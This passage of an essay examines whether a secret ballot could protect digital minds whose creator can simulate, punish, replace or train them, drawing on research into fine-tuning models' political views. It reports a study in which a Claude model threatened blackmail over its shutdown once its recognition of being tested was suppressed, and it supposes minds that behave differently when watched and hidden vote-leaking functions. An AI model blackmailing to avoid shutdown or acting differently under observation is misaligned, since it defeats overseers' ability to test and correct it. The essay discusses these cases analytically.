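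A secret ballot would hide which hundred or so copies had voted for Y. If the company deleted one copy at random, there would be about a 99% chance that the copy had obeyed. The voting system could pass the cryptographers' test, because the company made its forecast without learning anything from the system.

Nineteenth-century canvassers could forecast group results too, as at South Nottinghamshire in 1851. But they had to ask the voters, who could lie, whereas the company that created a digital mind can watch it vote.

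Computers can also predict human votes to some extent. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI representatives that would learn a shareholder's views and vote for them at company meetings. It cites earlier research in which language models accurately predicted people's votes on new policy statements from their past votes. These systems have to infer a person's opinions from a limited record, whereas a company that created a digital voter could run the voter itself as often as it could afford to.

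### When the forecast could fail

The forecast assumes that the copies vote independently. If a scandal about X breaks on the morning of the election and all the copies hear about it, thousands could switch together. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two copies' votes raises the variation due to chance on election day from about 10 votes to about 100. Trials that all used the same news would not reveal this.

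How precisely the company can predict a single copy depends on where the copy's randomness comes from. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) compares two ways of simulating an opponent before playing a game against it. In one, the player learns exactly what the opponent will do, even if the opponent is a robot that chooses at random, so the player can win every time. In the other, the player learns only how likely each choice is.

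A company that could reproduce a copy's situation exactly, including its random numbers, could predict that copy's vote in the same way. If the company could not obtain the random numbers, it would learn only that the copy had a 99% chance of voting for X. But random numbers would not hide the vote of a mind that firmly prefers Y, because it would vote for Y in every trial. To become unpredictable, it would have to let chance decide its vote, and then it would sometimes vote for X.

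The trials also have to resemble the real election closely enough that the mind behaves the same way in both. A mind that could tell them apart might vote for X whenever it suspected a trial and for Y on election day.

Current models sometimes recognise tests. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It did not, but its internal activity included patterns for "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some of the runs. A digital voter might likewise fool its creator by recognising a test, but the creator could suppress its suspicions and run the test again.

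The mind has a worse problem if it cannot tell a trial from the election. A voter at Pontefract in 1872 knew he was at a real poll. Suppose 10,000 copies vote in the election, and the company also runs trials with one copy each, deleting any trial copy that votes for Y. A copy that cannot tell which situation it is in has a one in eleven chance of being in a trial if there are 1,000 trials, and an even chance if there are 10,000.

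Suppose a copy would lose four times as much from being deleted as it would gain from voting freely. By the reasoning that applied to tenants, it should obey once its chance of being in a trial exceeds one in four, which happens at about 3,300 trials. Since it cannot tell a trial from the real election, it would obey in the real one too. The company could therefore influence a perfectly secret vote by running enough trials beforehand.

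OpenAI already tests how its models are likely to behave before it releases them. It ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and monitors flagged about half as many cases of serious misbehaviour as they did for Sol. This estimates how often the model will misbehave, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. We do not know how accurately such tests would predict a vote, since voting is so unlike coding.

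### Punishing or replacing the whole group

The company does not need to know which copies disobeyed if it is willing to punish all of them. Suppose it announces that it will delete all 10,000 copies if more than 200 vote for Y. It expects about 100 votes for Y, and 200 is three standard errors above that, so it would rarely have to delete copies that behaved as they had in the trials.

If the copies decide independently, this threat is weak. One copy's vote for Y makes a difference only if exactly 200 others have voted the same way, which is very unlikely. But copies of the same mind, given the same information, may well reason alike, which would make them easier to threaten as a group as well as easier to predict. A copy that decides to ignore the threat should then expect most of the others to ignore it too, and the company to delete them all.

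A landlord who evicted a whole village lost his rent until he found new tenants. The company could replace its voters much more cheaply. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copies of one mind could take over hardware another mind had been using. The company could load 10,000 new copies onto the same computers, though it would lose whatever the old ones had learned since it created them.

The company could also act before the election, before any copy had disobeyed it. If the mind voted for Y in 600 of the 1,000 trials, the company could copy a different mind instead of creating the 10,000 copies. It would then be choosing its voters, as a patron did when he put his servants' names on his burgages, and a secret ballot does not prevent that.

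Legislators might also be tempted to treat copies as a group. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities. They also think that if minds would sacrifice themselves for a common goal, the law might have to penalize them by frustrating that goal, or punish their creators. Treating copies as a group could be reasonable in a conspiracy case, but legislators would have to make sure that a company could not use the same principle to punish copies for their votes.

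### What the company would have to give up

An independent organization could run the mind on its own computers during the election. This would stop the company from watching the vote, changing it or pausing the voter. But the company would have to hand over a working copy of a valuable product and trust the organization not to leak it.

A host that only provided a computer for the day could not keep the mind's vote secret from the company. If the mind went back with its memories intact, the company could read how it had voted. The host could erase those memories by restoring the mind to its state before the vote, but the company could then run the restored mind through the same election and would probably get the same answer. So the company would also have to give up its own copies of the mind, or stop running them in simulated elections.

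Someone would have to check that the company wasn't running illegal election trials. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital mind that could act as an inspector. It would have full access to a private computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then forget everything else. Its code could be public, so that anyone could see how it worked. Such an inspector could look for the trials without revealing the company's other secrets, though the company would lose the right to use its own computers as it liked.

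The host might also become a new patron, with the same power over the voters that the company had given up, much as the Admiralty had power over dockyard workers. Several organisations could share control, so that no single one could read or change a vote. The company might also have hidden something in the mind before handing it over. Bostrom and Shulman raise this problem for AI systems that enforce treaties, where a less expert party might fail to find a hidden function the other side built in. A digital voter's creator could, for example, train it to reveal its vote later through an innocent-looking choice of words.

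The company's forecast would be less reliable if the mind, once created, could spend some weeks reading, thinking and talking to other voters where the company could not observe it. Shulman expects copies to diverge once they have different experiences. If the company could not tell whether this period would change none of the 10,000 copies' votes or a fifth of them, its forecast would range from about 7,900 to 9,900 votes for X. This would work only if the company could not reconstruct the conversations, since otherwise it could simulate them too.

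To allow this, the company would have to stop resetting the mind to an earlier state and accept that it no longer knew exactly what the mind wanted. That could be dangerous for everyone else. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI development has to avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. A mind that can privately change its opinion of a candidate might also privately acquire a harmful goal. Astra's developers treat its reduced monitorability as a safety problem, and their reasons would still apply if a later model could vote. It might be possible to inspect a mind for dangerous plans without looking at its politics, but nobody has shown how to do this reliably.

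Election officials could also mix the copies' votes with everybody else's before counting them, as British officials did with the papers from different villages. The company would give up little, only a separate result for its own copies. Suppose officials count the 10,000 copies together with 90,000 other voters, whose total for X the company can forecast only to within about 1,000 votes. If 300 copies voted for Y instead of 100, the company would not notice. But if half the copies expected to vote for X switched to Y, X's total would be almost 5,000 votes below the forecast, and the company could probably guess why. Mixing also wouldn't hide what the company had learned from trials it had already run.

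Protection from deletion would help the mind even if the company knew exactly how it had voted. In the compliance condition, it lowers the loss rather than the chance of being found out. The law would also have to cover milder punishments, such as slowing the mind down, altering it or storing it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that companies might reasonably spend about 0.1% of an AI system's running costs on saving its state. Storage may therefore be cheap, but it would still prevent the mind from voting at the next election.

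The company would have to keep running minds that opposed it, perhaps for longer than they were useful, or pay somebody else to run them. This would be like a landlord giving up the right not to renew a lease. Like a landlord, the company could also make excuses, saying that it had shut down a mind for being slow or expensive, so an independent body would need to approve each shutdown or guarantee the mind a place to run afterwards.

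This remedy seems the most useful of the four, because the others depend on keeping a secret from a company that may be very good at discovering it. But it protects only existing minds. Unless the law also limited how many new voters the company could make, the company could keep all 10,000 disobedient copies running and outvote them by creating 20,000 obedient ones. Even with such a limit, it could design the new voters to want X to win.

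## Whether secrecy helps when the creator has shaped the voter's preferences

If a company has trained a digital mind to favor candidate X, the company doesn't need to watch it vote. Even if the ballot is perfectly secret and the mind is safe from any punishment, it will still vote for X because it wants X to win.

Secrecy prevents anyone from punishing voters for their choice, but it doesn't affect how they came to prefer a candidate. If a digital mind's creator set its preference during training, the mind has no disagreement to hide. Faggot votes survived the Ballot Act for a similar reason, though their makers had to find men who already agreed with them.

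The compliance condition gives the same result. A mind that already wants X would cast the same vote whether it followed its own preferences or the company's, so v, the value of voting its own way, is zero. The company gets the vote without making a threat, even if q, the chance of punishment, is also zero.

Training could also help the company by making a mind care less about voting freely. If the tenant who stood to lose £20 had valued a free vote at £1 instead of £5, he would have obeyed at any chance of punishment above one in twenty, instead of one in four. A mind with weak opinions might therefore need a more secret ballot to vote freely than a mind with strong opinions would.

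Bentham's distinction between threats and persuasion does not cover a creator who sets a digital mind's preference in training, because the mind had no earlier opinion to change.

### When training fails

The company's plan depends on the training working. Suppose it creates 10,000 voters and a fifth of them prefer Y. If they vote openly and fear deletion, X gets all 10,000 votes. If they vote in secret, X gets 8,000 and Y gets 2,000, so X's lead among them falls from 10,000 to 6,000. Secrecy would also protect minds that first preferred X but changed their opinion after seeing what he did in office.

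Nobody can yet measure how often a digital mind would turn out differently from what its creator intended. The nearest evidence comes from language models. Researchers have changed the models' political answers by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a small set of examples.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, OpenAI's 2025 model, on different sets of answers to 200 economics questions. One version learned from right-leaning answers and another from left-leaning ones. The answers were dry, defensible and entirely about economics. Afterwards the models also answered differently on criminal justice, the environment and even holidays, mostly in the political direction of the economics they had learned.

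Another model scored each answer for political lean. The table gives the average change on political and cultural subjects that the training data did not cover.

| Training data | Number of examples | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.19 to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.17 to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.14 to the right |
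| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.13 to the left |
| Workplace advice that stressed structural causes of problems | 50 | 0.15 to the left |

The scale has no everyday meaning, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing kinds of training. The workplace advice is the most worrying, because an employer might use something like it. Training on 50 answers about topics such as hiring and performance reviews moved the model's politics almost as far as training on 200 left-leaning answers about economics.

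When Graham and colleagues asked open-ended questions about particular groups of people, the model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did. The effects were smaller in other tests. On a set of opinion-survey questions, a score for partisan lean moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Gemma-3, an open model from Google, shifted less than GPT-4.1. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data, about half of the leftward shift remained, but the rightward shift was still clear in only two of ten subjects.

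The models trained on right-leaning answers also became more likely to choose the right-hand turn at a fork in the road. That looks more like an association with the word "right" than a political conviction.

Training can also change a model's preferences in ways the trainer did not expect. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) taught one copy of the model Qwen2.5-32B to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites, and another copy to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern version to become more conservative and the coastal version more liberal. Instead, both changed in much the same way, and neither clearly moved left or right. The original model rated its support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, at 5 out of 9, while the new versions often rated it at 0. When asked to explain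 such answers, the new versions sometimes contradicted themselves or produced nonsense. For example, after rating its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, the southern version once explained that it should have said 9.

Even a clear shift does not prove that a model learned from the content of its training data. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a popular political quiz whatever the training data was about. Graham and colleagues' main result is harder to explain this way, because training on left-leaning and right-leaning answers to the same questions moved the model in opposite directions.

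Developers can also train a model to be more even-handed. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded the model Qwen3-14B for treating left-wing and right-wing subjects in the same tone and for giving useful answers about both, using about 500 prompts for each aim. Its score for even tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for useful answers from 51.6% to 95.1%. These scores measure how the model treats the two sides, not which side it would vote for. But in a test that the training had not covered, the model also valued the lives of people from different groups more equally than before.

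### How long the changes last

A company would want its voters to keep supporting X when someone argued with them, but the models' existing opinions are only moderately stable. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine models on 24 political issues, with the questions asked in several ways. The model's position never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.

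Beliefs from training seem to last better than beliefs from instructions. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained false facts into some models and told others to accept them. The trained models usually kept their false beliefs when another model argued against them, while the instructed models often gave theirs up. These were beliefs about facts, and political loyalties may behave differently.

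A company that controlled the computer would not have to rely on training alone. Instructions can shift a model's politics, at least on the surface. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers had models play a right-wing authoritarian character, every model's answers moved in the intended direction. A left-libertarian character had mixed effects on the smaller models' economic answers. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct method. Researchers shifted models' political answers by altering some of their internal signals as they ran, without retraining.

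These experiments suggest that a developer can easily change a model's political answers but cannot be sure exactly how they will change. A company could reduce this uncertainty by training twenty versions of a mind, testing them all, and copying only the one that most reliably wanted X. Its 10,000 voters would then share any flaw the tests had missed, so it would be more likely that all of them failed to vote for X than that one in five did. Secrecy would then mostly protect minds that changed later through their own experience.

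The experiments are much weaker evidence about minds with interests of their own. As far as anyone knows, a language model that rates a policy from 0 to 9 has nothing to lose if the government adopts that policy. A digital voter might care a great deal about staying in existence, or about the price of computing power, and might turn against X if he threatened either. Landlords had the same trouble in 1846, when farmers would not vote for cheaper corn. But a creator that can train a mind's opinions might also be able to train its interests, for example by making it indifferent to deletion. We do not know whether the voter's interests or the creator's training would prove stronger.

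### Four kinds of voter

There are four cases, depending on whether a creator has shaped a mind's preferences and whether the creator can see the mind's vote.

| Did the creator shape the preference? | Can the creator see the vote? | What happens | What secrecy achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The mind obeys if it has enough to fear | Nothing, because there is none; introducing it would free the mind |
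| No | No | The mind votes as it likes | It protects the mind as it protected a tenant who disagreed with his landlord |
| Yes | Yes | The creator gets the vote, and can find and replace minds whose training failed | Nothing, because there is none; introducing it would free only the minds whose training failed |
| Yes | No | The creator gets most of the votes anyway | It protects minds whose training failed or wore off |

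Secrecy could help a creator that had successfully shaped its voters' preferences. If 10,000 copies voted openly for X, journalists and rival candidates could notice and ask who had made them. Under a secret ballot, the creator could claim that its minds held a variety of opinions, and nobody could prove otherwise. Officials could publish a separate total for the copies, which would reveal the bloc without revealing any one copy's vote. But the creator would see the total too, and could punish the whole group if too few had voted for X. Counting the copies' votes together with everyone else's would protect those that disobeyed, but it would also hide a bloc that voted as its creator wanted.

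### Upbringing

Human voters don't choose their first opinions either. Most learn some of their politics from their parents, and few people think this makes their votes worthless.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, ask whether people could rightly build new minds that reliably support certain rights and privileges for existing humans, who might otherwise lose everything to a much larger digital population. They think this could be a sensible compromise, and compare it to how societies protect expensive minorities such as the elderly, the disabled and the British royal family. But they also ask whether there is something wrong with "precision-engineering" a mind's preferences to ensure that it consents.

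Parents and schools pass on values through teaching, discussion and scolding, and these values often include respect for parents and for existing institutions. Shulman and Bostrom expect people to object more strongly if parents chose a child's dispositions by altering the child's genes. Some objections would be practical, such as the danger that oppressive governments would misuse the technique. Citing the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel, they also describe a deeper worry that it may be wrong in itself to control a child's inclinations in detail, with an engineer's attitude and by methods that bypass the child's mind. The child would have no chance to argue with or ignore a choice made before she was born, as she could with a lesson.

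Shulman and Bostrom do not settle whether this worry is right, but they see two reasons why it might be weaker for digital minds. First, parents who choose nothing still have a child with some character, but there may be no such default for a digital mind, since its programmers have to train it on something. Second, an engineered human might have deeper feelings that conflict with the engineered ones. She might feel terribly guilty about disappointing her parents, or suppress part of herself to please them. A digital mind might not have this problem if its designers could make it more unified than a human, or add the new preference with a "light touch" that left the rest of its life alone.

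Both reasons concern whether engineering a mind wrongs that mind, but an election also has to be fair to everybody else. The comparison with upbringing is weaker on this point. Parents influence only a few voters each, and they disagree with one another, so much of their influence cancels out. A company that trained a million voters would influence them all in the same direction. If a political party could decide how a million human children were brought up, its opponents would be alarmed even if it used only ordinary methods, such as bedtime stories.

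Competition between companies might restore some variety, but would not guarantee it, because developers could produce voters with similar opinions without coordinating. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* compared seven models and found that the larger ones leaned further towards the libertarian left.

### Choosing without a default

Even if a programmer has to give a mind some preferences, a preference for X need not be one of them. The company could train the mind to be honest and good at its job, and let it choose between the candidates itself.

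Leaving politics out is difficult. Graham and colleagues also trained a model on balanced answers about economics, and it still ended up politically to the right of the original model. The company might therefore influence its voters by accident. It seems reasonable to treat this differently from deliberately making supporters, as we do when a school unintentionally makes more of its pupils Conservative. But a company that influenced its voters deliberately would claim it was an accident, and the effect on the election would be the same either way.

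If somebody has to choose a digital voter's preferences, a group of citizens might choose more fairly than a company. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a small experiment in which researchers retrained a model, Llama-3.1-8B, to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's political bias visibly fell. By the researchers' measure, it acted on its preferences 36.6% of the time before retraining and 30.0% afterwards, so they were not a very strong guide to its behaviour in either case.

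This could be a good way to design an assistant, but it is strange for a voter. If 10,000 minds reproduced the assembly's opinions, counting their votes would count those opinions 10,000 more times. The minds would add something to the election only if they could come to disagree with the assembly.

### Whether an engineered preference can be the mind's own

If a mind knows exactly how the company trained it, has read the arguments for Y, and still wants X, it would be odd to say that its opinion belongs to someone else. Many people keep the religion or politics of their childhood after thinking hard about it, and we regard those beliefs as theirs. Bostrom and Shulman say that giving an AI specific motivations is "not generally wrong", although some ways of doing it may be. They also want designers to create minds that are likely to approve of having been created.

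A mind's approval is weaker evidence when its designer also arranged that approval. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, and warn that informed consent does not reliably protect even a mind as intelligent as a human adult if the consent was engineered. The company could train a mind to support X and also to feel, whenever it reflected on this, that it had reached the view by itself. A better test would be whether good arguments and new evidence can ever change the mind's opinion. If X took bribes and the mind did not care, we would have more reason to doubt that it was using any judgement of its own.

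But even a mind that passed this test could be part of an unfair election. All 10,000 copies might support X sincerely, thoughtfully and for good reasons, and the company would still have turned money into 10,000 votes. It would have wronged the citizens whom those copies outvoted.

### Minds trained to accept their place

The company might care less about candidate X than about laws that affect its business. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that developers will be tempted to train AI systems to express a preference for servitude, to disagree with the idea of digital rights, or to deny that they are sentient, whatever the truth. Developers will also face some commercial pressure in the other direction, because customers will want companions and assistants that seem to have feelings. A company could satisfy both demands by selling a mind that is charming and affectionate but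 says it never wants time off.

Suppose a company's 10,000 digital minds voted by secret ballot in a referendum on whether digital minds may refuse work, and 9,900 of them voted against having this right. Officials would record a free decision by an overwhelming majority.

Some of these minds might really prefer to serve, while others might only have learned to say that they do, and asking them would not tell us which. Secrecy could help a mind that had been hiding its wishes from its creator, since it could vote for the right to refuse and still claim afterwards that it prefers to serve. But training that controls what a mind says might also control how it votes, because the creator could have rewarded the same answer in every setting.

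A rule against all shaping would be dangerous, however, because developers also shape AI systems to make them safe. In a thought experiment, Bradley and Saad describe Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers' brains. The company confines her, watches her and modifies her goals so that she will not threaten humanity. They argue that treating a mind this way could easily wrong it, and that developers should delay creating such minds until they have dealt with the ethical problems. They do not suggest creating minds and leaving their goals to chance.

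The law would therefore have to permit some kinds of shaping and forbid others. Training a mind not to murder is easy to defend, training it to vote a particular way is not, and training it to support human property rights falls somewhere in between. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a large majority of contented digital minds, motivated to uphold the rules that protect humans, might keep both groups safe. This might be wise, but those minds would also vote on taxes and welfare, with views on property that their creators had chosen.

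### Limits on creating voters

A limit on the number of voters a company may create would work like the abolition of small boroughs in 1832, which did not depend on hiding anyone's vote. If each creator could supply only a small share of the electorate, its influence over those voters would matter less, and nobody would have to examine their opinions.

Shulman and Bostrom think we would accept limits like this for humans if we could reproduce as easily as software. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably ration permits or require parents to leave a deposit for each child's needs. Enforcing such a limit on digital minds would mean inspecting private computers. Somebody would also have the power to issue permits, and a government that gave them mainly to its friends would be choosing its voters, as Liverpool's corporation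 was accused of doing with its freemen.

They also suggest making the creator of a copy share its own vote. A person who made nine copies of herself would have a tenth of a vote, and so would each copy. This removes the reward for making copies. It seems fair at first, when all ten think alike, but much less fair after twenty years, when their lives and politics have diverged and each still has a tenth of a vote. A company normally has no vote to share, so its minds would have none under this rule unless the law created an allowance for them.

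Any of these limits could exclude minds with a good claim to be heard. Preventing a company from creating a mind takes a vote from no existing mind, although it may prevent a good life. If the company creates the mind anyway, refusing it a vote punishes it for something its creator did. A limit on creation is therefore better than a limit on voting, as long as it works. Where it fails, the least bad answer may be to fine the company heavily and give its minds the vote slowly enough that the company gains little from them at the next election.

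### Keeping creators away from the electoral register

The law could also bar a company from giving its own products the vote. An independent body would decide which minds could vote, and the company could not apply on their behalf or choose the date.

The company could get round a simple version of this rule by selling its minds to a friendly foundation, which would then register them. Patrons used friends and relatives in the same way. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover everybody who had trained a mind or paid to run it. Somebody has done so for every digital mind, so a strict rule would exclude them all. It would also conflict with Bostrom and Shulman's principle that a being's origin does not affect its moral status.

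A more generous rule would let a mind vote once it had lived outside its creator's control for some time. This would give it a chance to hear other opinions and reduce the creator's power to punish it. Eighteenth-century freemen who had bought their freedom had to wait twelve months to vote, for a similar reason. The right length of time is hard to choose, though, because digital minds may run much faster than human ones, and a year would feel like a thousand years to a mind that thought a thousand times as fast as we do.

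In 1782 Parliament took away customs officers' votes because the government had power over how they voted. This made elections a little fairer but left the officers with less protection, because candidates no longer had any reason to care what they wanted. Digital minds excluded because a company had trained them would similarly lose their main means of changing the laws on training.

### Inspecting the training

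Governments could instead require companies to publish what they were training their digital minds to want, and send auditors to check. This would mainly catch companies that had written down a plan to make supporters of X.

Inspecting the training data would be much less useful against a careful company. Graham and colleagues' training data passed an automatic check for objectionable material, and an auditor who read fifty sensible answers about performance reviews would have little reason to suspect a political purpose. Auditors would learn more by questioning the mind before and after its training. They could start with a simpler test. When Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the original model's instructions, its answers usually shifted in the same direction as they did after full training. But the test missed some large changes, so finding no shift would not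 prove much.

Auditors would also have to repeat their inspections. If a company can alter a mind's politics while the mind is running, as researchers have done with language models, it could pass an inspection in March and change its voters' politics in May.

Inspections would cost money and require the company to reveal trade secrets, but the larger danger is political, because someone has to decide what a fair training programme looks like. Phan and colleagues used other AI models to judge whether answers were balanced, and chose which subjects counted as opposites, such as gun control and the right to bear arms. A ruling party that controlled these choices could make its own opinions the standard.

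It is also unclear what should happen to a mind that fails the audit. The auditors could retrain it, but then they would be shaping its preferences too, perhaps against its will. They could take away its vote, but humans raised by fanatics keep theirs. Letting the mind keep its vote and punishing the company would be fairer, but the company might be willing to pay a fine to win a close election.

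### Letting an earlier self decide

Bostrom and Shulman suggest another safeguard, for minds that already exist. Anyone who wanted to modify a mind would first save a copy of its current state. The saved version would then review how the modified version behaved and approve or veto the change.

If the company retrained a mind that preferred Y, for example, a saved earlier version could see that its successor now campaigned for X and reject the change. This would protect a mind better than asking for its consent beforehand, when it would have to guess what the change would do, or afterwards, when it might be happy with its new opinions. Somebody independent would have to run the saved version, since a company that could retrain the mind could also tamper with its judge.

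The main drawback of giving an earlier self a veto is that it may not be a good judge. Many people at forty hold opinions that would have horrified them at twenty, and we do not let their younger selves overrule them. The veto should therefore cover only changes that somebody else makes, not what a mind learns from experience. But a company could try to disguise retraining as experience by controlling what the mind read and whom it met.

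A veto also means switching off the modified mind or changing it back, and the mind may object. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had language models draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. One clause treated returning an agent to an earlier version as a harm that required the agent's consent. The models were mostly recombining ideas from human law, so this is no evidence of what a digital mind would want, but the conflict is real, because a modified mind that had been running for a year would have a year of memories and friendships to lose.

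The veto would also do nothing about a mind's original training. If the company had trained the mind to want X from the beginning, its earliest saved state would also want X and would veto any attempt to make the mind more open-minded.
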